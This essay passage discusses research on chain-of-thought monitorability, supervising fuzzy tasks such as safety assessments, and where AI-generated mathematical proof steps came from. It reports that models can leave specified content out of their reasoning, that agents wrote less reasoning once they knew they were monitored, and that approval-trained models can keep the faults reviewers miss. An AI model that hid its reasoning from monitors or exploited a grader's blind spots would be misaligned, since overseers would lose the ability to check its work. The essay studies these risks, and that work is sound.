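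The causes are hard to avoid, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked at two things: how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what a chain of thought contains. They found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as the base model's perplexity falls. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token,

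perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*), with *n* = *N*.

A model's perplexity falls from 4 to 2 when the probability it gives each correct token rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which is the goal when developers first train a model on text. Some changes in architecture also had this effect. To keep the reasoning visible, developers would therefore have to give up some of the improvements they want most.

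Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. Step grading is often used in reinforcement learning, so it might make the written steps less reliable as evidence, though the study's summary does not specifically identify step grading as a cause. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

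In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and the results do not show how often models do it without being asked. 凤凰网科技 also mentions an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. Grading steps could therefore leave an overseer with less reasoning to assess.

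The outlook for monitoring models' written reasoning was better not long ago. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended written reasoning as a promising but possibly fragile aid to oversight, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of that time did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that, by September 2026, safety researchers were saying Astra reasoned less in visible text.

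The earlier OpenAI study suggests, as one remedy, using a smaller model that reasons at length. Such a model can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. This approach takes more computing time and doesn't help with tasks that only the largest models can do.

### Tasks with no clear test of success

Most work has no formal checker like Lean. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't state the rule they use. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

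Bowkis and colleagues' main example is research on whether a new AI system is safe to release. Researchers cannot put a system in a dangerous situation to see what it does, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty in artificial settings. Someone then has to decide how much each test reveals about real behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if they did not intend to deceive anyone.

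Training on human approval can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten coding errors but only one out of ten errors in experimental design. If a set of papers contains 100 of each, the reviewer misses 10 coding errors and 90 design errors. A model trained on the reviewer's approval has a strong incentive to avoid coding errors but very little to avoid design errors, so its work will look better while keeping most of the faults the reviewer misses.

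Splitting the task into steps helps if people can judge each step more accurately than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues think it remains an open question whether they can do this in safety research, because some of the steps will be fuzzy too. "How relevant is this experiment to the system we want to release?" is a smaller question than "Is the system safe?", but experts may disagree about it just as much.

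Combining the answers is a problem even if every step is right. Imagine ten papers, each of which would be twice as likely to find what it did if the system were safe. If the papers are independent and the initial odds are even, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the risk is about 0.1%. But suppose that all ten papers use the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers reveal nothing. The risk is then

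0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

or about fifty times higher. No individual paper needs to contain a mistake. Debate and similar methods usually assume a simple rule for combining the parts, and Bowkis and colleagues know of none that handles such shared uncertainty well. The withdrawn manuscripts are a simple case of the same problem, since one wrong sign brought down three papers.

Developers might instead train models on tasks that people can check and hope that the ability carries over to other tasks. For example, a model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. Some people expect training on many checkable tasks to carry over in this way, and point out that models already write well, even though writing has no clear right answers. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models could have learned it directly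 from human feedback. Checking whether an ability has carried over to a task that nobody can yet judge would require either a way to judge that task or a good theory of when abilities carry over.

An overseer who rewards results and lets the model find its own steps depends heavily on the grader. When the grader is Lean and the formal statement is right, a model can earn the reward only with a valid proof. If the grader is instead a person with blind spots, the steps that satisfy the grader can differ from the steps that do the task well, and the grader will have trouble noticing.

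### Where the steps came from

The mathematical proofs show that current models can produce steps their overseers did not know, but they don't show that outcome training alone taught the models to do this. A model could have learned much of the method from pretraining data or from feedback on individual steps during later training, and published accounts rarely reveal how much came from either.

For OpenAI's October release, outsiders can't even rule out hints in the prompts. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used. Those ten also came with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. OpenAI called the summaries reasoning traces, a name that Leech and colleagues reject. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), an earlier set of results, included what the company called reasoning walkthroughs. Summaries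 like these can help a reader follow a proof, but they leave out most of the failed attempts and small decisions that would show how the model found it.

Existing research supplied some of the material. Leech and colleagues say the zeta function paper introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting primes and similar numbers) and makes two existing methods work together. Much human mathematics may be done the same way. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covers a dispute over academic standards and earlier work related to the August results. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Whoever is right about credit, the proof of a new theorem can contain many steps that were already known.

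In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the company's early work on reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". This description fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes common the solutions that a pretrained model could already produce, but only rarely. It doesn't show how rare those solutions were, or whether the pretrained model could have produced the new code in the Unique Games proof at all.

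The small experiments on parity and multiplication can answer such questions because the researchers wrote the training data and knew exactly how many worked solutions it contained. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the rewards used for a much larger model, but that training started from a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human text. To measure how much outcome training adds to a frontier model, developers would have to compare the same model before and after that training, with enough attempts to detect very rare successes. They would also have to disclose any rewards or demonstrations for individual steps. An overseer in a field with few worked examples would learn more from that comparison than from another list of solved problems.
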